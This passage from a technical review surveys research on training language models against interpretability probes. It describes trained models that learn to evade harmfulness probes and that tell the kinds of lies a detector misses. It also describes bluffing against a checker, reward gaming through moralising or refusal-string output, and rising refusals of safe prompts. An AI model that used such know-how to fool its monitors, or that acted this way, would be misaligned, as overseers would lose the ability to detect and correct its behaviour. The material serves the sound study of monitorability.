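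A further control added only the direct gradient. The team started from a loss scored by a frozen copy of the model, so the gradient reached the trained model only through its token probabilities. They then added the original probe's hinge penalty, computed on the trained model's own activations. With the penalty added, the original probe's AUROC was only 0.67 on Mistral, compared with 0.82 without it, and 0.74 on Llama, compared with 0.84. Along with the Countdown results, this is good evidence that the direct gradient causes most of the damage, at least in models of this size and over runs this short.

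The rotation of the concept's direction does not explain the damage. Training through the probe rotated the difference of means by up to 62 degrees on Mistral, but the frozen-copy reward rotated it by about 50 degrees and the original probe still scored 0.84. A probe can keep ranking answers correctly while the difference of means rotates, so a developer can't infer from the angle alone that a monitor has failed.

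Switching to another layer's original probe would not have helped much either, because the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards. The penalty acted at layer 19, but its gradient also passes through the earlier layers.

The 400-update run on Mistral, which left the original probe with an AUROC of 0.30, also used gradients through the probe. At that AUROC the probe ranks answers backwards, but reversing its scores would give only 0.70, well below the refitted probes. The activation vectors had also grown longer. The team excluded tokens from the loss when their activations were more than twice as long as the starting model's median, and training eventually pushed tokens past this limit, so the loss could be low only because the penalty no longer applied to them.

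### Why the two monitorability claims agree

Libon and colleagues concluded that training against updated probes does not undermine later monitoring, while Fel and colleagues found that such training ruins the original probe. These findings are compatible because they concern different levels of monitoring. Libon and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness using newly fitted linear probes (level 2). Fel and colleagues later obtained almost the same result at that level, 0.84 to 0.86, and also tested the unchanged probe (level 1).

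The earlier results already suggested this, since the direction of the updated probes' weights had changed by as much as 90 degrees during training. A probe that needs to change that much to stay accurate is unlikely to work with its original weights.

Anyone who trains with an updated probe already has the labelled examples needed to refit a probe. The risk is greater for another team that fitted a monitor earlier and still runs it unchanged, because if the monitor began to miss harmful answers, it would look as if the model were giving fewer of them.

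### Rewards from a frozen reader

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. Checking such claims normally takes a strong language model with web search. The team paid for those checks once, on answers by Gemma-3-12B-IT to about 21,000 questions, and fitted probes to predict the results. Their method then has four steps:

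1. A probe marks each checkable claim in a long answer.
2. A second probe estimates the probability that the claim is false.
3. If this is at least 0.7, the model reconsiders the claim in a separate context and chooses to keep, retract or correct it.
4. Another probe, one for retractions or one for corrections, scores the result, and this score becomes the reward.

During training, all the probes read a frozen copy of the starting model. The frozen copy also judged in writing whether each correction was readable and specific, and the reward was zero or negative if it was not. This limited how far the model being trained could raise its score with strange text.

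After 360 updates, the complete system had 58% fewer hallucinations than the starting model. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the trained model making fewer false claims in its ordinary writing. Inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it made the rest of the answer more accurate, which contributed 35 points, and the corrections themselves contributed 13. Without insertion, the reduction was 31%, about what the untrained model achieved with the probes and inserted corrections. Much of the 58% reduction therefore came from running the probes alongside the model, and less from the reward.

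Training did improve the corrections. A separate language model with web search graded them, and Prasad and colleagues' results for single attempts imply that the model resolved about 17% of the detected hallucinations before training and 52% after it. The grader had also supplied the labels for the probes, so the grader and the probes could share some errors.

As a side effect of the training, the model stopped defending true claims that the detector had wrongly flagged. It defended about 37% of them before the training and none afterwards. The training rewarded corrections and retractions but not defending a correct claim.

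The probes still worked on the trained model's own activations. The detection probes caught about 62% of hallucinations before training and 61% after, with roughly the same number of false alarms. This is a mild test, because the reward did not depend directly on those two probes once they had selected a claim. The team tested the reward probes more severely by having the trained model write 32 responses to each flagged claim and using the probes to choose the best. This resolved about 55% of the detected hallucinations, whether the probes read the trained model or the frozen copy.

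That result covers the choice among a model's own responses, not the original probes' AUROC on a fixed set of texts, which the harmfulness experiment measured. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might teach the model to evade the probes.

### Lie detectors and the pressure on the text

Even without the direct gradient, training still rewards text that the probe misjudges. The remaining gradient makes any low-scoring answer more likely, whether the answer is harmless or the probe is wrong about it. A frozen reader has the same weakness. Its activations for a given text never change, but the model can write different text that the probe misjudges.

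*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studied a setting where undetected lies are rewarded. Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a user's question, a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened.

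The lie detector was a linear probe fitted to 5% of the examples. It read the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of a reply. For the rest of the data, the researchers simulated reviewers who preferred the lie unless the detector flagged it and a more careful reviewer checked it. A truthful reply was worth 1 point, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1.

These values determined which reply in each pair was labeled as preferred. DPO trained the model directly on the labeled pairs. For GRPO, the researchers trained a reward model, a network that predicts the preferences, and then used it to score new replies. The detector therefore affected training only through the labels, and it was always applied to the original model.

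If the detector catches a share t of the lies, a lie is worth on average

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

This is less than the 1 point for telling the truth whenever t is above one third. A model that could not tell which lies the detector would miss should therefore become honest even with a poor detector. In the experiments, however, models trained with GRPO lied in over 85% of replies when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. They had learned to tell the kinds of lies that the detector misses.

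The GRPO model lied in 93% of its replies when trained with a detector that caught 57% of lies, and in 8% when the detector caught 95%. The original Llama model lied in 22%. A more accurate detector leaves fewer undetected lies in the data, so the reward model has fewer examples from which it could learn what those lies have in common. When Cundy and Gleave gave the reward model the true point values instead of noisy preferences, GRPO needed a more accurate detector to produce honest models. Better reward models could therefore make it harder to train honest models.

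The second factor was exploration. DPO kept lies below 25% for realistic detectors, and to 15% with a detector that caught 82% of them. A model trained with DPO learns from existing replies, so it can pick up a general preference for lying but has little opportunity to discover which lies escape detection. With GRPO, the model generates new replies and each one is scored. Suppose a model tells the truth 70% of the time, a detectable lie 29% of the time and an undetectable lie 1% of the time. The average reward is 0.43. An undetectable lie scores 1.57 above that average and a truthful reply scores 0.57 above it, so each undetectable lie is reinforced almost three times as strongly. In a group of eight replies, the number used in these experiments, the chance of at least one undetectable lie is about 8%.

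The third factor was the strength of the KL anchor. GRPO maximised

reward − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

where p₀ is a version of the model fine-tuned on the preferred replies, which rarely lied. This KL divergence averages over the trained model's probabilities, unlike the forward version in the general loss. If p₀ would use wording that gets past the detector once in a million replies, a model that always uses it has a divergence of at least ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. At β = 0.1 this costs 1.38 points, more than the 1 point that an undetected lie gains over the truth. At β = 0.01 it costs only 0.14, so the lie pays. The reward model's scores have a different scale, so the example shows the mechanism and not the actual threshold.

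The experiments showed this pattern with a detector that caught about 68% of lies. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of replies were undetected lies, but lying fell towards zero as β increased. With a detector that caught 91% of lies, β mattered much less, and under DPO it made no significant difference. An anchor can only preserve honesty that the reference model already has.

The changed wording strongly affected the detector's scores. In one test case, the detector gave a plain lie from the dataset a probability of being deceptive above 0.9999, but gave a false, evasive reply from a GRPO-trained model only 0.0006. Many undetected lies still scored well above truthful replies, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also caused more false alarms.

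Response length can have a similar effect. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that, as responses grew longer during training, models easily evaded probes that averaged over a response or read only its last token. A probe that learned which tokens to weight most heavily was robust to length.

A model can also score well with a frozen reader by writing text that is harmless but useless. Fel and colleagues continued training with their frozen-copy reward for 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama. Harmfulness on the prompts used for selection stayed at 0.01, and the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral and 0.86 on Llama. But the answers to harmful prompts had grown to the maximum length and consisted of moralising monologues or strings of refusal phrases. Neither the probe nor the harmfulness score detected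 this deterioration.

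## What happens to probes when nobody trains against them

A probe can fail after ordinary fine-tuning that does not involve it, because fine-tuning changes the model's activations while the probe's weights still fit the old ones. A drop in a probe's performance after training with a penalty is therefore evidence of obfuscation only if it is larger than the drop that similar training without the penalty would have caused.

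### Quantization and fine-tuning

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured this decline on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Duan fitted linear probes for four concepts at six layers and applied them unchanged after twelve kinds of update. Five were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that the model needs fewer computing resources to run. The other seven were fine-tunes: three LoRA corrections (for general instructions, safety and the removal of personal information), the same three merged into the model's weights, and one safety fine-tune with QLoRA, which trains a LoRA correction on a quantized model.

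This gave 2,520 comparisons. Duan counted a probe as badly degraded if its AUROC fell by at least 0.05, and as unusable if it ended below 0.70.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Badly degraded | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantization | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
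| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Duan's explanation is that quantization is designed to preserve the model's outputs, which seems to keep the activations nearly unchanged too, whereas fine-tuning is not. QLoRA damaged the probes most even though 4-bit quantization alone did very little, so the fine-tuning is the likelier cause. Merging a LoRA correction into the weights made almost no difference, and nearly the same probes failed with or without merging.

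The concept mattered as much as the update.

| Concept | Median AUROC before | Badly degraded | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information in the text | 0.85 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful request | 0.95 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situation (artificial examples) | 0.98 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Unsafe request, as opposed to a safe one that sounds unsafe | 0.99 | 7.9% | 0% |

Duan suggests that personal information is a narrow feature, which may lie along directions that fine-tuning easily displaces. Two of the seven fine-tunes also retrained how the model handles such information. The probes for personal information also started out weakest, so a smaller drop was enough to make them unusable. The probes for unsafe requests stayed stable even after fine-tuning on safety data, so training a behaviour does not necessarily break a probe for a closely related concept.

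All these probes read the user's prompt. In a smaller test, probes that read the model's response lost 0.08 AUROC, compared with 0.03 for probes that read the prompt. The harmfulness penalties in the earlier experiments also acted on responses, so 0.08 may be the better baseline for them.

### Repairing a probe without labels

In most of the cases Duan checked, the updated models still contained the information. Probes refitted on these models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Ordinary training can even make a concept easier to read. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that newly fitted probes for truth made fewer errors on the post-trained versions of OLMo-3 than on the base model.

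Refitting needs labelled examples. A cheaper repair, called realignment, needs only some unlabelled text and the old model:

1. Run the same texts through the old and new models, and record the old activation h and the new activation h′ for each text.
2. Find a matrix M and a vector c that bring Mh′ + c as close as possible to h, for instance by least squares. This is an affine map, meaning a linear map plus a constant shift.
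3. For each new text, apply the map to the new model's activation and give the result to the original probe.

In the two-dimensional example, the original probe computes h₁ − h₂ − 1.5. Suppose fine-tuning turns every activation (h₁, h₂) into (h₁ + h₂ + 1, h₁).

| Texts | Old activations | New activations | Original probe, new activations | Original probe, after the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (0, 0), (2, 2), (4, 4) | (1, 0), (5, 2), (9, 4) | −0.5, 1.5, 3.5 | −1.5, −1.5, −1.5 |
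| Harmful | (3, 0), (5, 2), (7, 4) | (4, 3), (8, 5), (12, 7) | −0.5, 1.5, 3.5 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 |

On the new activations the probe gives both groups the same scores, so its AUROC is 0.5. Three pairs of old and new activations that do not lie on a line are enough to find the map, which is (h′₂, h′₁ − h′₂ − 1). Applying the original probe to the mapped activation gives

h′₂ − (h′₁ − h′₂ − 1) − 1.5 = −h′₁ + 2h′₂ − 0.5

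This is another linear probe on the new activations. It scores a text without any input from the old model, and fitting it used no labels, so the new activations must still contain the difference between harmful and harmless texts. If fine-tuning had given both groups the same average activation, no affine map could have separated the averages again.

Dingeto found much faster drift than Duan, in far smaller models. Probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training in all three runs. They also failed in all six transfers between models trained from different random seeds. An affine map fitted on about 7,000 unlabelled pairs restored full accuracy in all nine cases. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss, so the drift had also stretched or mixed some directions. Even refitted probes failed or got much worse after the collapse that Dingeto saw when training activations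 towards their reconstructions, and after RECAP's heads were removed, so realignment could not have helped in those cases.

Duan tried realignment on 216 combinations of model, concept, update and layer. The probe did not need repair in 105 of them, and realignment repaired it in the other 111. The criterion for repair was lenient (recovering half the lost AUROC or bringing it back above 0.70), but recovery was nearly complete for the two most fragile concepts. Probes for personal information returned to 0.85–0.86, compared with 0.855 before the updates, and probes for harmful requests returned to 0.95–0.96, compared with 0.951. Maps fitted on mismatched pairs made the probes much worse, so an arbitrary map would not have worked.

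### Good rankings with a bad threshold

AUROC does not measure how a monitor performs at the specific threshold used in deployment. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probe thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later public version. They ran 18 tests across 16 updates. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, and Duan's criteria would not have flagged any of the 18 probes.

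False alarms rose from 1.0% to 15.1% in the largest change, from the base version of Mistral 7B to its instruction-tuned version. A fairly modest uniform shift in scores can cause a rise this large without changing the ranking. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If every score then rises by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new average and flags about 15%.

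One update, from Mistral 7B Instruct 0.1 to 0.2, produced the opposite error. The share of harmful prompts above the threshold fell from 74% to 37%, while AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

Realignment with an affine map still left the false-alarm rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases that Shire and Kim tested. Recomputing the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the average rate within 2% of its target in all nine cases where they tried it. A new threshold does not repair a ranking that has got worse, so a developer may need both realignment and a new threshold.

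### Rotation is a poor measure of damage

As in the harmfulness experiments, the direction that encodes a concept can rotate substantially during ordinary training without making a probe much less accurate. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted probes for unsafe requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Tsatsos then applied the probes unchanged to a chat version of each model and a version fine-tuned on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The difference between the mean activations for unsafe and safe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

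A linear probe's scores change only when activations move along its weight vector w. If the two groups were round clouds of equal size and the only change were a rotation by an angle θ, a probe would keep cos θ of their separation, or 87% at 30 degrees. On the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the probes kept 88% to 98%. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a request starts with "How", rotated about as much, so the rotation was not specific to the safety direction.

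These results look much better than Duan's, but the difference may be partly due to the concept being probed. Tsatsos used XSTest, a set of unsafe requests and safe ones that sound unsafe, and Duan's most stable probes also came from it. But when Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on refusals, ordinary XSTest probes on the 3-billion-parameter version lost about 8 to 10 points of AUROC. Probes that describe an activation by its angles to a fixed set of reference examples lost less, and those angles stay the same when all the activations are rotated together.

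### A model that learns to bluff

Reinforcement learning can shift a probe's scores towards a false answer even when the reward does not depend on the probe. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on logic problems where it must decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. The model earns a reward r for answering that the statement does not follow, but only if a program accepts its supporting evidence. It earns a smaller reward b for answering that the statement follows, even without a valid proof.

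Suppose that when the statement does not follow, a bluff earns b = 0.6 and an honest answer earns r = 0.62 if the program accepts the model's evidence. If the program accepts it 77% of the time, an honest answer earns 0.48 on average, so training favours bluffing. In ten runs on the easier problems, the model ended up giving the honest answer at most 1% of the time.

Before this training, Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a linear probe that told the two kinds of problem apart with 99% accuracy, using the activation at the end of the prompt.

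| Measure after training | Ten runs that ended in bluffing | Runs that ended honest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the original probe at its old threshold | 51–73% | 91–99.6% |
| AUROC of the original probe | 0.92–0.99 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Accuracy of a refitted probe | 97.5–98.8% | 97.5–99.6% |

At its old threshold, the original probe's outputs matched many of the model's bluffs. But it still ranked the problems well, and a refitted probe was almost as accurate as before. So the model still represented the truth, though it no longer gave it in its answers. This fits the definition of obfuscation, even though training didn't reward the model for evading the probe.

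A possible explanation is that the probe partly detected the answer the model was about to give. Before training, this answer almost always matched the truth, so fitting the probe could not separate the two. But the planned answer cannot explain the high AUROC after training, because the bluffing models gave nearly the same answer to every problem.

Other reinforcement learning may also reduce the information a model reports more than the information in its activations. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), accuracy at recalling information from context fell from 59% to 51% in a version of OLMo-3 trained on programming for 2,400 steps. Refitted probes for that information showed no trend, although the paper cautions that this does not prove the information stayed constant.

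### Telling drift from obfuscation

A probe's score can fall because the model behaves better, because its activations have drifted, or because a penalty has taught it to evade the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* warns that drift alone can lower the score while the unwanted behaviour continues. On live traffic, the Mistral update that halved the share of harmful prompts flagged would have looked like a drop in misuse. Shire and Kim could rule out that explanation because they used the same prompts before and after the update.

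Testing both versions of a model on the same labelled texts rules out better behaviour, but it does not separate drift from evasion, and neither does realignment. In the obfuscating change from the first section, training added 4 to the second coordinate of every harmful activation. For those six texts, this is the same as the linear map

h′ = (h₁, h₂ + 4(h₁ − h₂)/3)

because h₁ − h₂ is 3 for the harmful texts and 0 for the harmless ones. An affine map can reverse this change as easily as it reverses drift. A successful repair therefore shows that the information survived, but not why the original probe lost it. A failed repair is ambiguous too, because the concept may be gone or may have moved into a nonlinear encoding.

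A control run with the same model, data and number of updates but no penalty helps show why a probe deteriorates. If the unwanted behaviour persists and the probe deteriorates much more with the penalty than without it, the penalty is the likely cause. In the best existing comparison of this kind, Fel and colleagues trained with the same probe, with and without gradients through it.

In a rougher comparison, only 4% of Duan's harmfulness probes ended below an AUROC of 0.70 after an ordinary update, whereas the probe that Fel and colleagues trained through fell below that level within 50 updates. Their probe started with a lower AUROC and read responses instead of prompts, which may explain part of the difference.

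## What readability and probe penalties cost

A control run without the monitor term also shows how much that term hurts performance. Dingeto compared how well the RECAP model and its control predicted new text. Most studies of probe penalties compare the trained model with the starting model on benchmarks, and use a KL anchor to limit how far the model changes. The prediction loss and the KL anchor are both measured in nats, but the loss measures error in predicting text, while the anchor measures change from the starting model.

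### Distance from the data and from the starting model

A language model's average loss on held-out text has two parts:

average loss = entropy of the text + KL(data ‖ p)

The entropy is the unpredictability of the text, which is the same for every model, so if training raises the loss by 0.01 nats, it raises the KL divergence from the data by the same amount. A KL anchor instead measures KL(p₀ ‖ p), the distance from the starting model, regardless of how well that model predicted the text.

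Suppose a text continues with A or B equally often. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the trained model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Both models have a loss of 0.92 nats, but the KL divergence between them is 0.83 nats. If training instead moves the model to the correct probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69 nats, but the anchor still penalises the KL divergence of 0.19 nats.

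Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so increasing the loss by Δ nats multiplies perplexity by e^Δ. For small increases, each 0.01 nats raises perplexity by about 1%.

### The price of readable words

| RECAP setting | Rise in loss (nats) | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Story and marketplace models | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Pythia-160M, 8 words, plain loss, λ = 1 | 0.047 | 4.8% |
| Pythia-160M, 64 words, plain loss, λ = 1 | 0.064 | 6.6% |
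| Pythia-160M, 64 words, balanced loss, λ = 0.1 | 0.010 | 1.0% |
| Pythia-160M, 512 words, balanced loss, λ = 1 | 0.14–0.20 | 15–22% |

The figure for the story and marketplace models says little about ordinary text, because their perplexity on the template-based stories is only about 1.3.

The 1% rise in perplexity for 64 words is an average over three seeds, with a 95% interval from −0.015 to +0.034 nats, or from a 1.5% fall to a 3.5% rise. Single runs are noisier. When Dingeto lowered λ under the plain loss with 64 words, the change in log perplexity was 0.064 nats at λ = 1, 0.027 at 0.3, 0.052 at 0.1, and −0.003 at 0.03. A weaker penalty should not raise perplexity more, so differences of 0.02 or 0.03 nats between single runs are probably noise. The increase for 512 words is far outside that range in all three runs.

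The 512-word list likely hurts the model's predictions more than the 64-word list does because it takes up more of each activation. An activation in Pythia-160M has 768 entries. If every word had its own perpendicular direction, 64 words would take up a twelfth of the space and 512 words would take up two thirds. Directions can overlap, but then each word that is present adds noise to the readings of the others. Most of the 512 words also have little bearing on the next token, so the model uses capacity to keep information it would otherwise discard. A larger model has longer activations, so the same list might hurt its predictions less, but this is untested.

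The last row has a λ ten times higher than the row above it, as well as more words. The loss for the word heads is an average over the words, so the weight per word is similar in the two rows (0.1/64, or 0.0016, and 1/512, or 0.0020). But the head that identifies the word eight tokens back had ten times the weight in the larger run, which may account for part of the drop in performance.

With 64 words, a nonlinear head made the words no more readable than a linear one did, but the loss rose by 0.09 nats in a single run. The higher loss and extra computation also continue for as long as the developer wants the words to stay readable. Applying the heads only at every tenth step needs about a tenth of the extra computation, but Dingeto did not measure how that schedule affects the loss.

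### What the probe-penalty studies report

Libon and colleagues give the weight β of their KL anchor but not the divergence of the trained models. The weight does imply a rough ceiling on that divergence. Suppose the average probe penalty starts at 1.6. The KL term starts at zero, so if training lowers the total loss, β × KL cannot end above 1.6. The divergence is then at most 0.1 nats when β is 16 and 0.4 nats when β is 4. This ceiling assumes a fixed probe and applies only to the text on which the anchor is computed.

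| Study | KL term in training | Text the term covers | KL of the trained model | General ability | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libon and colleagues, harmfulness | Forward, β = 16 (Mistral) or 4 (Llama) | Reference answers to harmless prompts | Not reported | At least 95% of the starting level, by selection | Disrupted text, few clear refusals |
| Libon and colleagues, honesty | Forward, β = 16 | The starting model's own answers to harmless prompts | Not reported | At least 95%, by selection | No disrupted text found |
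| Fel and colleagues, frozen-reader reward for harmlessness | Forward, β = 16 or 4 | Reference answers to harmless prompts | Not among the main results | 98% (Mistral), 104% (Llama) | Refusal of 14–20% of safe prompts |
| Prasad and colleagues | None described in the main text | – | Forward, 10–20% larger on unsupported claims than on supported ones | MMLU down 2 points, nine other benchmarks within 1 point | No defence of true claims that the detector flags |
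| Wehner and Fritz, probe penalty | None | – | Not reported | WikiText perplexity 33.9–34.0, against 34.2 without the penalty | Toxicity still rises |
| Wehner and Fritz, DPO with probe labels | Reverse, implicit in DPO, β = 0.1 | Responses to toxic comments | Not reported | WikiText perplexity 36.9–37.0, against 37.2 with a text classifier | Perplexity on toxic comments rises from 39 to about 41 |

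The values of β are not comparable across rows, because Libon and colleagues weigh β against a hinge penalty averaged over tokens, whereas DPO multiplies the log-probabilities of whole responses by β.

Wehner and Fritz found that the probe penalty barely worsened prediction. Perplexity on held-out toxic comments was 33.3 without the penalty, 33.4 with one probe and 33.6 with ten, which are increases in loss of 0.005 and 0.009 nats. On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the penalised models predicted slightly better than the unpenalised one, by 0.006 to 0.009 nats, which suggests that differences of this size are noise. The penalty also did little to reduce toxicity, so its small effect on prediction is unsurprising. Perplexity on toxic comments is an ambiguous measure, because a less toxic model should assign such comments lower probability. The rise from 39 to about 41 under DPO,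 or 0.05 nats, may therefore partly reflect reduced toxicity.

The KL figures from Prasad and colleagues are useful because they separate the text that training should change from the text it should leave alone. They compared the hallucination-trained model with its starting model, token by token, on completions from both. The divergence was 10% to 20% larger on unsupported claims than on accurate ones, and they take this as a sign that the training was targeted. But a gap that small means the model's predictions on accurate claims moved almost as much, and the gap varied considerably between seeds.

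The model's ordinary answers changed little on other checks. They contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, down from 63.6 before training, so the model had not reduced its errors by making fewer claims. In 1,000 blind comparisons, a language model judge chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. But when the system inserted corrections into the text, the number of claims fell to 59.1, and repeated corrections occasionally caused the rest of an answer to degenerate.

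Probes can also make training much cheaper. Computing the rewards for the first 300 updates cost Prasad and colleagues about $3,800. They estimate that having Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the same corrections with web search would have cost about $344,000.

### What harmless prompts leave out

A KL term computed only on harmless exchanges constrains the model only on those exchanges, so it does not measure whether answers to harmful requests turn into refusals or gibberish.

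Averaging the divergence over realistic traffic would not help much. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is harmful, and the divergence is 5 nats per token on harmful prompts and 0.001 on all others. The average is about 0.006 nats per token, even though the model behaves very differently on harmful prompts.

Neither the anchor nor the benchmarks reveal the disrupted text that Libon and colleagues observed. Their benchmarks test knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and instruction following (IFEval), all on harmless prompts. A model can therefore do well on the anchor and the benchmarks while answering harmful requests with endless repetition, and such gibberish also lowers the harmfulness score. The team found the problem only because they also sorted the answers into categories.

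The anchor can fail to preserve a model's answers even to harmless prompts, if they resemble harmful ones. Fel and colleagues kept the same KL term in their longest runs with a frozen reader, but by the end the models answered only 40% (Mistral) and 58% (Llama) of safe prompts that sound dangerous, down from 98% before training. Such prompts are rare in a general pool of instructions, so an anchor on that pool does little to preserve the model's answers to them. A developer could add more of these prompts to the pool, or measure the divergence separately on harmless, borderline and harmful prompts.

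### How choosing a checkpoint flatters the result

Libon and colleagues tested each model after every update but reported only versions that kept at least 95% of the starting model's benchmark average. Their results therefore don't show how capable a model would be if training ran to the end.

The benchmark average is also imprecise because it comes from only 285 MMLU questions, 100 GSM8K questions and 100 IFEval prompts. For Mistral, the standard error is about 0.025 on an average of 0.47, or roughly 5%, which is as large as the loss the rule permits. Using the same questions for both models removes only some of this noise.

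Measurement noise matters more when there are more checkpoints to choose from. If a checkpoint's true ability is 93% of the starting level and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, it has a 25% chance of passing the 95% floor. With ten such checkpoints and independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is about 94%. Neighbouring checkpoints make similar mistakes, so the real chance is lower, but having more checkpoints still makes it more likely that one below the floor will pass.

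An average can also hide a loss on one benchmark behind a gain on another. The Llama model trained with 16 updated probes had the same average as its starting model, but its GSM8K score rose from 0.50 to 0.56 while its IFEval score fell from 0.58 to 0.51. IFEval fell in all six reported Llama runs. With only 100 prompts, none of these drops is conclusive alone. The ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 0.52 on IFEval, so the training may have removed an advantage that came with deleting refusals.

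Fel and colleagues added a second condition, that the model must answer at least 80% of a set of safe prompts. This changed the conclusion about the updated-probe method. At the penalty strength that Libon and colleagues used, harmfulness fell to between 0.05 and 0.07 by update 50, but the models answered only 36% to 52% of the safe prompts. On Mistral, no checkpoint at that strength or above met both conditions. Weaker penalties gave acceptable models, but their harmfulness was 0.16 or more.

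Libon and colleagues found refusals on at most 6% of safe prompts. The two results may be compatible, because they come from different points in training and because a broken or evasive response can leave a question unanswered without counting as a refusal.

Like the original rule, the stricter rule can overstate how often a model answers safe prompts. It required the model to answer at least 80% of one set of safe prompts, and Mistral trained with the frozen-reader reward answered exactly 80%. On safe prompts not used for selection, it answered 67%. Selection may explain only part of this gap, because the second set was also harder for the starting model, which answered 91% of those prompts compared with 98% of the first set.

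### Whether an anchor limits obfuscation

When the probe supplies the only other training signal, the model needs some constraint to keep its text coherent. Without a KL term, the Llama 3.1 8B model trained to lie detectably soon stopped producing coherent text. A probe can separate two kinds of activation even if the text behind them is nonsense. RECAP and the toxicity penalty need no added constraint for this purpose, because their losses already penalise poor prediction of real text.

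A KL penalty can keep the text coherent without keeping the probe accurate. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the token probabilities stay the same, so the KL divergence is zero and even a very large β would not discourage the obfuscation.

When gradients pass through the probe, extending the anchor to harmful prompts could make obfuscation more likely, because the anchor penalises better behaviour but not hidden activations. Suppose the starting model complies with a harmful request 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time. Reversing these probabilities, which is what the developer wants, gives a divergence of at least 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9, or 1.76 nats per answer. Hiding the harmful activations without changing the answers adds no divergence.

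Fel and colleagues' experiments fit this reasoning. Their version of the updated-probe method has only two terms, the penalty and the anchor, so weakening the penalty has much the same effect as strengthening the anchor. They varied the penalty's weight over an 80-fold range on Mistral and a 32-fold range on Llama. The original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 before training to between 0.52 and 0.74 at every setting. A relatively stronger anchor left more harmful behaviour in place without preserving the monitor. They ran each setting once and did not vary the anchor's own weight.

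An anchor can be more effective against evasion through wording, as it was in Cundy and Gleave's experiments with lie detectors. Their anchor applied to the same prompts as the reward, and it would also have limited any improvement that required unusual wording.

An anchor restrains both wanted and unwanted changes, so a fair test of a penalty is whether it does better than training less. Fel and colleagues made this comparison for sycophancy, which they measured as how often a model changes its answer to a factual question after the user disputes it. Ordinary DPO made the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3 more capable but also more sycophantic. Lowering the learning rate, filtering the data, and subtracting a sycophancy score from the reward each reduced both the capability gain and the increase in sycophancy.

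The Gradient × Input penalty from the bird experiments did better. Applied to the model's preference between two responses, it limited how much that preference depended on a sycophancy direction. Sycophancy stayed close to its level before DPO, and the model kept nearly all of the gains on six benchmarks. The result held at 13 and 32 billion parameters. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the AUROC of the original sycophancy direction fell only from 0.98 to 0.93, and a refitted linear probe still separated the two kinds of reply perfectly.

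## The dispute over training on interpretability signals

The main objection to training on interpretability signals is that developers may lose the means to find out whether the model is misbehaving, and may not notice the loss. They can measure other side effects, such as a rise in perplexity or in refusals of harmless requests. Researchers have argued about this objection mostly in blog posts and comment threads, especially since February 2026, when Goodfire published a plan to guide training with interpretability.

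### The case against

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, wrote in 2022, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He argued that training against a detector of bad thoughts improves some of the thoughts but also makes some of the bad ones harder to detect.

In March 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, turned this into a rule and called breaking it "the most forbidden technique". Under this rule, developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the process that produced it or on the method they use to inspect that process. They need that method to detect misbehavior, and training on it would teach the model to defeat it. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes both statements in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) and agrees with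 them for today's language models.

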